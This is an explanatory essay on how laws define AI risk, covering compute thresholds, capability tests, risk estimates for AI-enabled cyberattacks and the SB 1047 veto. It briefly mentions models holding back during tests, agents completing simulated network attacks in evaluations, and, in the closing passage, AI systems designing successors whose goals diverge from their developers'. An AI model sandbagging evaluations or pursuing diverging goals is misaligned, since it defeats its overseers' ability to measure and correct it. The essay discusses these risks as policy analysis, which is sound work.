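# Why AI risk is hard to define in law, and the measurable proxies regulators use instead

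## What must a legal definition of AI risk do, and what is a proxy?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) aim to reduce the risk that powerful systems will do serious harm. Such a law has to specify which systems, models or companies it covers. (A model is the trained program at the core of a system such as a chatbot.) Lawmakers have found it very hard to define that coverage by risk itself, so they mostly rely on things that can be measured, such as the computation used to train a model, its test scores, its number of users or the revenue of the company behind it. A measure that a law uses in place of risk itself is called a proxy. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on proxies, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

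### Risk, hazard, harm and capability

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a danger, a chance or a dangerous thing. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it as the "combination" of two factors: how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. This formula predates the Act, and safety engineers use nearly the same words. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, takes the engineers' wording as its starting point.

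Article 3 gives no formula for the "combination" of the two factors. The simplest method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people then counts the same as one that is certain to kill one person, because the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Many people would want the law to treat these accidents differently. Developers have chosen their own methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that adds a third factor, how easily people can detect or control a hazard, and scores the result from 1 to 64.

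Article 3 also does not define harm or specify how much risk is too much. The European Parliament's draft, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined "significant risk" by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whom it could affect, but the final article omits this definition. The closest it comes to a list of harms is its definition of "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. These harms have no common unit, so even someone who knew the probability of each would still have to decide how to weigh, for example, power cuts against a violation of privacy.

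Risk is different from harm, hazard and capability. A harm is the damage itself. A hazard is a potential source of harm or, in the broader wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), any event or activity with the potential to cause it. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* similarly distinguishes AI incidents, where harm has happened, from AI hazards, where it might. A capability is something a system can do, such as finding security flaws in software. If criminals can get access to a model with that capability, the model is a hazard, and if a hospital loses its records to their attack, it has suffered a harm. The risk depends on how likely such attacks are and how bad they would be. If only the hospital's own security staff can use the model, the risk may well fall, even though the model's capability is the same.

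The definition also assumes that someone can estimate both factors. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty instead of risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome. If Fry is right, a law can define risk well and officials will still be unable to measure it for those technologies.

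### What a scope rule has to do

A law's scope rule decides what it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, and where and when it applies. Most of the difficulty with AI is in defining what the law regulates.

A scope rule has to let a developer determine in advance whether the law applies, ideally before spending months training a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that otherwise some companies overcomply out of caution, others break the law without meaning to, and the public gets more litigation and less protection. Officials also have to be able to check whether the law applies, using information they can realistically obtain.

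The rule must then survive in court. The EU principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know precisely what their obligations are. Under the American vagueness doctrine, a law fails if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", as the Supreme Court put it in a 1926 ruling quoted by Schuett. Even words that look clear can be disputed. A federal energy statute covers the "small electric motor", which the Department of Energy interpreted in 2010 as a motor of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the department won in 2011 because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court has since abolished that deference, so an agency that put its own number on a loose phrase such as "frontier model"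 today would find it harder to defend that number in court, unless the legislature had expressly told it to set one.

Lastly, the rule has to cover the right cases. This demand pulls against the others, and traffic law shows why.

### "Drive safely" against 65 miles an hour

*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the speed limit to explain the difference between rules and standards. A limit of 65 miles an hour is a rule, because one fact, the driver's speed, settles the case. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a standard, because somebody has to weigh the circumstances to decide whether a driver broke it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

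In the mid-1990s, Montana limited daytime speed by a standard rather than a number. Drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper", given the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the road and the view ahead. In March 1996 a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour, on a dry road with hardly any traffic, and gave him a ticket. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's attorney general what speed would have been lawful there. He could not name one, or a safe speed for a driver in a sound car on a clear day. The answer would depend on the place and on the officer, and there were about 190 officers on the road.

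The judges struck down the speed provision by four votes to three, according to Deseret News' *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). They objected that the statute listed factors without weighting them, and that calculating sight lines and stopping distances is a job for highway engineers. They did not strike down the laws against reckless and careless driving. They also applied a test for criminal statutes, so a vague AI law backed only by civil fines would not necessarily be struck down. Montana then returned to a numerical limit, which Deseret News' *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn* gave as 75 miles an hour on interstate highways. Today the state has both a limit of 80 on rural interstates and a general duty to drive prudently, according to *Montana’s Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties*.

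A numerical limit has drawbacks too. Had the limit of 75 been in force in 1996, Stanko would have broken it, although the court found no evidence that he had endangered anyone. A rule that covers harmless cases like his is over-inclusive. The same limit would have been under-inclusive as well, because it would have missed dangerous cases such as somebody driving at 70 in thick fog. Most rules have both faults. A rule can even make matters worse, because people who know where the line is can move right up to it. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, and a reveller who obeys it by playing music at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour. Over-inclusion can be a minor problem, though. A ban on leaving any litter in a park covers apple cores, which do no damage, but carrying an apple core home is little trouble.

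In principle a standard avoids both errors because the judge can consider all the circumstances, but drivers have to guess what it requires, and some guess too high and others too low. Korobkin adds that people read ambiguous laws in their own favour, so both the reveller and the sleeper expect to win.

Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they suit areas where similar cases come up often. Standards work better where cases are rare, varied or quick to change. This favours a standard for advanced AI, which has few developers and changes every year. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended roughly this approach: begin with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", supervise closely, and write more specific rules as regulators learn. But their advice concerns the duties a law imposes. A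 company can argue with its regulator about what "safe and secure" requires once both know that the law applies. Whether it applies needs a firmer answer, so it makes sense to combine a precise rule on scope with a broad duty.

### Schuett's six requirements

Schuett turned these demands into a checklist in a 2019 paper, since revised. A legal definition should not be over-inclusive, a requirement that in EU law follows from the principle of proportionality, or under-inclusive, which would make the law ineffective. It should be precise and understandable, as legal certainty and the vagueness doctrine require. Good drafting practice also calls for a definition that is practicable, meaning easy to apply with ordinary information, and flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. Schuett drew the list from EU and American law alone and admits that the grading is subjective.

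The term "artificial intelligence" defines a law's scope poorly, though it is the obvious candidate. A definition based on achieving goals in the world covers programs that play games, but may exclude a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Definitions based on human intelligence rely on a term that has no settled definition itself. Excessive breadth is a practical problem because most AI is harmless. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes spam filters and computer games among its examples.

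Courts often deal with vague words, but Schuett argues that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is extremely vague. Leaving the definition to judges would give them the same problem to solve.

Schuett instead proposes that lawmakers start from the particular risk they want to reduce and define the law's scope by the causes of that risk. The causes may be how developers make a system (the technical approach), what people use it for (the application) or what it can do (the capability). The table shows whether Schuett thinks each kind of definition meets each requirement.

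| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids over-inclusion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Avoids under-inclusion | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Nothing passes the second line, and capability also fails the first. An industrial robot and a vending machine, for example, can both move physical objects, but only the robot is much of a danger. Schuett therefore favours combinations, such as a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). In Schuett's reading, the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already did this. The term "AI" was an "empty shell", and annexes listing techniques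 and high-risk uses set the real scope.

This works well for facial recognition but much less well for a model that can write software, give medical advice and draft a legal brief, because no list of uses describes such a model. Schuett, discussing future systems with general, human-level intelligence, wrote that applications would be less useful for defining them and that "generality" is too vague a capability to put in a statute. Today's general-purpose models already pose much of the same problem, and lawmakers have responded by looking for a number to use instead.

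### From compute to capability to risk

Regulators routinely use numbers in this way. A driver's speed, for example, is a proxy for the danger of a crash. Fry describes how European meat inspection uses the presence of bacteria such as salmonella to measure the risk to public health. In both examples, one measurement stands directly for the danger. The usual AI scope rule adds a step, using computation as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk.

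Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are operations such as addition or multiplication on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPS, by contrast, means operations per second and measures speed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and the compute thresholds in AI laws are of similar size.

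Compute can stand for capability because models have tended to become more capable as developers used more computation to train them. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare models, gauge capability more directly. They do not measure risk either, even when they are about safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveyed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. The other 174 leave out severity, which is half of the AI Act's definition of risk.

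Lawmakers usually want to regulate frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models of their time. The AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and the Biden order calls them "dual-use foundation models", though the two categories have different boundaries. Schuett and colleagues define frontier systems as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and Article 3 of the AI Act uses almost the same test for "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 then defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, which makes the link from capability to risk part of the definition. A relative test like this keeps up with the technology, but developers cannot apply it without knowing what everyone else's best model can do. A fixed compute threshold does not require that knowledge.

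Either link can fail. A better training method can produce a dangerous model with too little compute to trigger the rule, and the rule may cover a very capable model that poses little risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that rules which stack one proxy on another are especially likely to drift from their purpose, partly because people begin to optimize for the measure itself (Goodhart's law). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for compute thresholds but still calls them a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy". It prefers them to capability tests as the main trigger because no set of tests can account for every risk a system might pose.

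Lawmakers accept an indirect measure such as training compute largely because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an official can verify the figure. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then it is too late to regulate how the developer trained it.

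## Why is the risk of an AI model so hard to estimate?

A law would not need proxies if somebody could calculate a model's risk directly, as regulators in a few industries do for other risks. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance is that any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant per year, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024).

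Engineers cannot watch an aircraft for 114,000 years, so they reach such figures by breaking an accident down into smaller events that they can observe, estimating how likely each one is and combining the results. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large application of this method. Its fault trees start from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Its event trees start from one fault, such as a loss of coolant, and trace what happens as each safety system works or fails.

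The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail before it does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption fits advanced AI poorly, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of tasks and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

Records of past incidents have so far been little help in estimating the risk. Jackson and colleagues report that databases of software flaws usually omit whether attackers used AI, even when other sources confirm that they did. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found gaps in the data on how often attacks succeed, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations.

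### What a model can do, and for whom

Before training, a developer can only forecast what a model will be able to do, and testing it afterwards gives only a partial answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated corporate network on which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, never completed the attack in ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it three times in ten in an April evaluation, and six times in a later one. Performance on the network also rose by up to 59% when testers let agents use 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off.

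With so few attempts, chance also has a large effect on the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. If testers miss an ability altogether, perhaps because the model holds back during tests, every estimate that relies on their results will be too low.

Capability is also only one part of risk. A terrorist planning a biological attack, for example, has to get through several stages. Anterola and colleagues point out that a chatbot mostly helps with the stages that depend on information, while others depend on materials or on laboratory skills learned by practice. Even extensive help with planning would leave the chance of success small if the physical stages remained very hard.

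Risk also depends on safeguards, access and defences, and no single organisation sees all of them. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on criminals and society's weak points. The facts also change quickly. The ransomware group Cl0p used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them, so an estimate based on its older attacks may already be wrong.

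### Rare disasters

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 999 of every 1,000 successful cyberattacks cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, and more than 90% of it comes from the single disaster. An analyst with records of 300 attacks has roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing no disaster and therefore estimating the average at $1 million.

Murray and colleagues say that damage from real attacks probably has a similarly lopsided shape, and that experts find the extreme cases hard to judge by intuition. They expect their own method to underestimate the total risk in such cases and recommend modeling the extremes separately.

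Regulators also disagree on how much of this kind of risk to accept. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

### Risk compared with what?

Criminals attacked hospitals before chatbots could help them, so it makes little sense to blame a model for all the damage they do. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds. Koessler and colleagues would measure it in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far more harm than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

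Any such measurement needs a baseline, and people disagree about whether it should be a world without AI, a world with today's models, or a world that also contains the models competitors are about to release. OpenAI's safety framework compares a model's help with biological threats to the tools available in 2021. A new model may add a lot to what those tools offered but almost nothing to what a rival released last month. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company includes its rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Many small increases in risk could then add up to a large one for which no company is accountable.

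The risk without AI is also getting harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in ways that outsiders cannot detect, so researchers may eventually have to recruit volunteers and compare how well they do with and without it. Even the damage from ordinary cybercrime is uncertain. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, but Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The threat of an AI system escaping human control has no earlier version to serve as a baseline.

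### A worked example

The simplest estimate of risk multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. The table applies this to ransomware attacks on hospitals in an imaginary country, using invented numbers.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage a year | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
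| Without AI | 1,000 | 5% | $4 million | $200 million | – |
| With AI, low estimate | 2,000 | 3% | $4 million | $240 million | $40 million |
| With AI, middle estimate | 2,000 | 10% | $4 million | $800 million | $600 million |
| With AI, high estimate | 2,000 | 30% | $4 million | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion |

Suppose this country prohibits the release of any model that adds more than $1 billion a year in expected damage. The developer could then release the model under the middle estimate but not under the high one. Any other limit between $40 million and $2.2 billion would also permit release under some estimates and prohibit it under others. The experts disagree about only one input, by a factor of ten, but subtracting the baseline magnifies the disagreement, so their estimates of the added damage differ by a factor of 55. If the damage per attack is also uncertain by a factor of ten,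 from $1.25 million to $12.5 million, the added damage could range from $12.5 million to almost $7 billion.

### Setting a limit on expected harm

Koessler and colleagues call a limit of this kind a risk threshold. It sets in advance how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model might be allowed to add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Lawmakers can write the limit as a single figure for expected harm. For deaths, regulators more often use a series of limits, with a much lower permitted frequency for accidents that kill 1,000 people than for accidents that kill one.

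The limit needs a scope as well as a number. American regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each of 30 in a million. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is roughly the same total. A rule for AI would have to set the period in which harm counts. Twelve months would suit the business year but would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The rule would also have to specify which causes count. It might include damage by criminals who use the model but exclude unemployment among workers the model replaces.

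Measuring risk in dollars or deaths gives different dangers a common unit, so a regulator can demand the same caution about hacking as about biological threats. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to estimate its model's risk first and then decide that this level is acceptable. But a limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy to do when the risk is so uncertain. One remedy that Koessler and colleagues suggest is to ask different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no assessor estimates the total risk.

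They do not think such estimates are reliable enough for deciding whether a company may release a model. For now they would use training compute as a first filter and rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. They would use risk estimates, along with expert judgement and ordinary principles of safe design, to help set those levels.

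### Six steps from a test score to a dollar figure

Murray and colleagues have gone furthest in showing how someone might produce these estimates. Their method has six steps, and they tried it on cyberattacks.

1. **Choose scenarios.** Combining types of attacker, target and method can produce hundreds of possibilities (560 in their example). They selected nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
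2. **Build a model of each scenario.** They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** They use incident reports and other data to fill in these numbers for attackers with little or no help from AI, and a security expert reviews the result.
4. **Choose indicators.** They picked two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
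5. **Estimate the effect of AI.** Experts judge how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer simulation turns the experts' answers into a range for the expected damage per year.

In the second step, the method estimates the chance that an attack succeeds by multiplying the chances of its stages, each given that the previous one worked. These stages may include breaking in, running malicious code and moving through the network. Modest help at every stage can therefore raise the overall chance a lot. If an attack has five stages with an 80% chance each, it succeeds about 33% of the time. An AI that raised each chance to 90% would raise the total to 59%.

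For the third step, the researchers tested whether the expert review could catch errors. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

The fifth step relies most on judgement, because no data link a benchmark score to the success of real crimes. Murray and colleagues asked 43 security experts to take part, and nine agreed. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, required about 50 sets of answers from each expert, so the researchers consulted the experts only on that scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts.

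The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. It fits a curve to each expert's answers, draws a random value for every input from one expert's curves, calculates the damage, and repeats the process many times. This shows how uncertainty about the inputs affects the result, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Some experts who were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others seemed as confident as everyone else. On the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts'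 figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher. If the simulated experts were equally conservative in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low.

A few results are probably products of the method. AI appeared to reduce the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers say this is partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled hackers, and partly because these experts gave narrow ranges that left out the most expensive outcomes. The researchers also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard and that defenders do not respond. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

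The benchmarks are also out of date. The study assumed that the best model in October 2025 could solve about 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as too easy to reveal differences between new models.

### An estimate of $67.9 billion

Anterola and colleagues applied the same kind of multiplication to Claude Mythos Preview. They divided the $500 billion baseline among ten kinds of cybercrime, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and damage per success that produced that total. Then they estimated how many extra attempts the model would cause and how many of these would succeed. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a further 5,000 with it. They took a 60% success rate from the simulated network and assumed $4 million in damage per success, which gives $12 billion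 in extra damage a year. The extra damage from all ten kinds of cybercrime comes to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model over the internet.

The table shows their estimates of added damage per year for different kinds of release, using the low, central and high baseline figures.

| Who can use the model | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
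| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

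The range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion understates the uncertainty because only the baseline varies, while every other input stays fixed. Most of those fixed inputs are the paper's own, and it does not run the simulation that Murray's method calls for. The paper also estimates the chance that an attack on a company succeeds in two ways. It uses 60%, but multiplying the probabilities of the attack's separate steps gives 8.4%, which would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The paper also omits any benefit to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the extra low-skilled crime, the total would be $30.7 billion.

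The estimate for unrestricted release stays above $1 billion under all of these changes, which the authors regard as their firmest result. They borrow the $1 billion comparison from California's SB 53, although that law applies the figure to a single incident. The same calculation, however, gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from phishing and other low-skilled crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore also rule out unrestricted release of much weaker models, so the result depends more on how low the limit is than on what Mythos Preview can do.

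The figure for vetted customers is far less reliable. It assumes that vetting would remove 99.9% of the exposure to low-skilled criminals and 91% of the exposure to state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. The paper has no measurements to support either number. It calculates that a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted access allows to stay below $1 billion, and offers this as a target for auditors to check. It gives no figure for biological weapons because it found too little evidence to support one.

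### Kaminski's objection

Better data would not satisfy every critic. The legal scholar Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a political choice. Risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and it tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, often members of marginalised groups. It can present policy decisions as technical ones. It also tends to assume that society will adopt a technology and to look for ways to fix it, when it might sometimes be better not to use it at all.

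Her first point applies to the estimates above. The $500 billion baseline excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because these are hard to measure, and Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for bias or lost jobs. A regulator who relied on this work would have a figure for ransomware but not for discrimination. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators may want to begin with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, and develop measures for the others as well. The danger is that regulators who begin this way never develop those other measures.

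Koessler and colleagues offer a better reply to the charge that risk estimates disguise policy choices as technical ones. They accept that any limit involves hard moral judgements, such as how much to value a human life and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. But companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model, and an explicit estimate at least exposes them. A reader who thinks that vetting would stop far fewer criminals than Anterola and colleagues assume can change that number and recalculate the result, which nobody can do with a company's bare assurance that its model is safe enough. This reply works only if the inputs are public. Without the guesses behind it, a figure like $67.9 billion would look like a measurement, which is what worries Kaminski.

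A limit on expected harm could mean that some models never reach the market. Some industries treat any risk above a set level as unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce, and an AI law could do the same. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy to choose that level than the companies whose models would be regulated.

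## How do lawmakers and researchers frame the problem differently?

Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, two scholars of regulation whose work Fry summarises, list five tasks for a regulator: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and attach rules and resources to each category. Researchers can do much of the assessing, but they have no special authority to decide what is tolerable. The process ends with a decision about whether a specific company has to publish a safety plan.

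Researchers seldom frame the problem as a yes-or-no question. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes how a model's errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute grows, while its practical abilities improve less predictably. A scientist can publish a curve like that, state the conditions under which it holds, and revise it the next year. A legislator has to choose a point on it as the legal threshold, even though the curve has no natural cutoff. The EU chose 10^25 FLOP and the Biden order chose 10^26, and a company just above the threshold has good reason to challenge the choice in court.

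Judges need definite answers even where no statute sets a threshold. In a negligence case, for example, a court may have to decide whether a developer could have foreseen the harm. The article suggests that judges might treat a large amount of training compute as one sign that the harm was foreseeable.

### The veto of SB 1047

The two ways of thinking conflicted in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and it identified those models by the cost and computation of training them. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question was whether to regulate on that basis or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", and he favored the latter.

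Newsom warned that a law limited to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's standards would apply regardless of whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model that performed only basic functions would therefore have faced the same strict standards as one that helped to run a power grid.

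He did not explain how anyone would measure actual risk. The features he named are also proxies, based on use instead of size. They would pick out a small model that sorts medical records but could easily miss a general-purpose chatbot that helps a terrorist plan an attack, because the chatbot needs no sensitive data for that and makes no official decision.

California had no usable measure of actual risk to adopt. Three months before the veto, Koessler and colleagues had described risk estimates for AI as "still highly unreliable". Tests for dangerous capabilities did exist, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after the veto, pointed out that replacing the compute threshold with these tests would force every developer to run them on every new model, including a great many that obviously posed no danger. The tests were expensive, and startups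 could least afford them. Like Koessler and colleagues, the article favored using compute only as a first filter, with any restrictions depending on the test results.

This is a good reason why a law might start with compute, but it does less to address Newsom's worry about small models, which would still pass through the filter untested. Transformer also concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual deepfakes.

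Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, doubted that Governor Newsom meant what he wrote, noting that Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on small developers and now faulted it for leaving them out. Mowshowitz also expected rules based on use to be more burdensome, and quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who complained that firms seeking California state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

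According to Fortune (2024), Newsom proposed that a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, develop new guardrails. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) followed the next June. Reviewers of its draft included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. That September Newsom signed SB 53, which again uses training compute as a measure.

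### Model, system, use or company

Suppose one model drafts notes for a hospital, tells bedtime stories in a children's app and writes phishing emails for a criminal. A law could regulate the model, the systems other firms have built on it, each use, or the company that trained it. SB 1047 would have regulated the model. The AI Act mostly regulates systems according to their use, but adds separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models.

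In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should generally focus on how AI is used and the consequences of that use. They explain that much of the existing regulatory toolkit dates from a time when AI mostly meant predictive systems built for a single task, such as forecasting who will repay a loan. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants raise similar concerns about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover them. An auditor can also test such a tool by comparing its predictions with known outcomes.

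Generative models have no single task. A children's story may contain unsuitable material, a legal brief may cite cases that do not exist, and computer code may have security holes. These uses have little in common except technical features, such as the model's size and training compute, so rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Some bills confuse generative models with single-task ones. New Mexico's HB 60 defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can disclose this for a credit score, but nobody can for a poem written by a chatbot.

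A technical definition also encourages evasion. European law on genetically modified crops covers those altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation. Both methods cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. Wang and colleagues note that these crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, regards danger as a property of the model. Once the public can use a sufficiently capable model, people will use it for everything it can do, and if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall it. Enforcing a ban on a harmful use then requires finding every offender, whereas a rule for developers would have to cover only a few companies.

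Wang and colleagues partly agree with the lawmakers behind SB 1047. They accept technical proxies as a last resort, when a rule about uses is impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its costs. They think catastrophic harms, which SB 1047 also targeted, can justify such rules because punishing somebody after a pandemic would be too late. They object to the bill's requirement that developers assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, because the answer depends on what users and other companies later do with it.

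A regulator could start by tracing every step on the path to an attack, to see which safeguards a model weakens. Existing rules against biological weapons rely heavily on physical barriers, such as control of dangerous materials and laboratories, and a chatbot that explains biology probably leaves these in place. Safeguards that depend on keeping information from people, such as removing details of methods from published papers, are much more vulnerable. The regulator might then decide to screen orders for biological materials as well as, or instead of, regulating the model. But this work is slow, has to be repeated for every kind of harm, and does not tell a developer in advance whether the law applies.

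### Which harms, and when

People who favour different units often have different harms in mind. The AI Act, as Fry describes it, is mainly concerned with safety and fundamental rights. It bans practices such as social scoring and, with some exceptions, inferring emotions at work or school. It treats many systems used in education, hiring, policing and border control as high-risk, and companies must have these assessed and registered before sale, much as they would with a dangerous product. Koessler and colleagues concentrate on threats to public safety and security, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

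A proxy that works for one group of harms can be useless for another. A biased hiring tool may need very little training compute, so a compute threshold would miss it. A model that could help someone build a weapon might be sold as an office assistant, a use that no list of high-risk uses would include.

Loss of control fits especially badly into a law about uses, because it could begin before a model has any customers. Fortune (2026) reported in July on a statement by researchers at AI companies who feared that AI systems might take over much of the work of designing their successors while the systems' goals diverged from what the developers intended. Each generation might build the next one faster. All of this could happen inside a company, where a law that took effect only when somebody sold or deployed the model would not yet apply.

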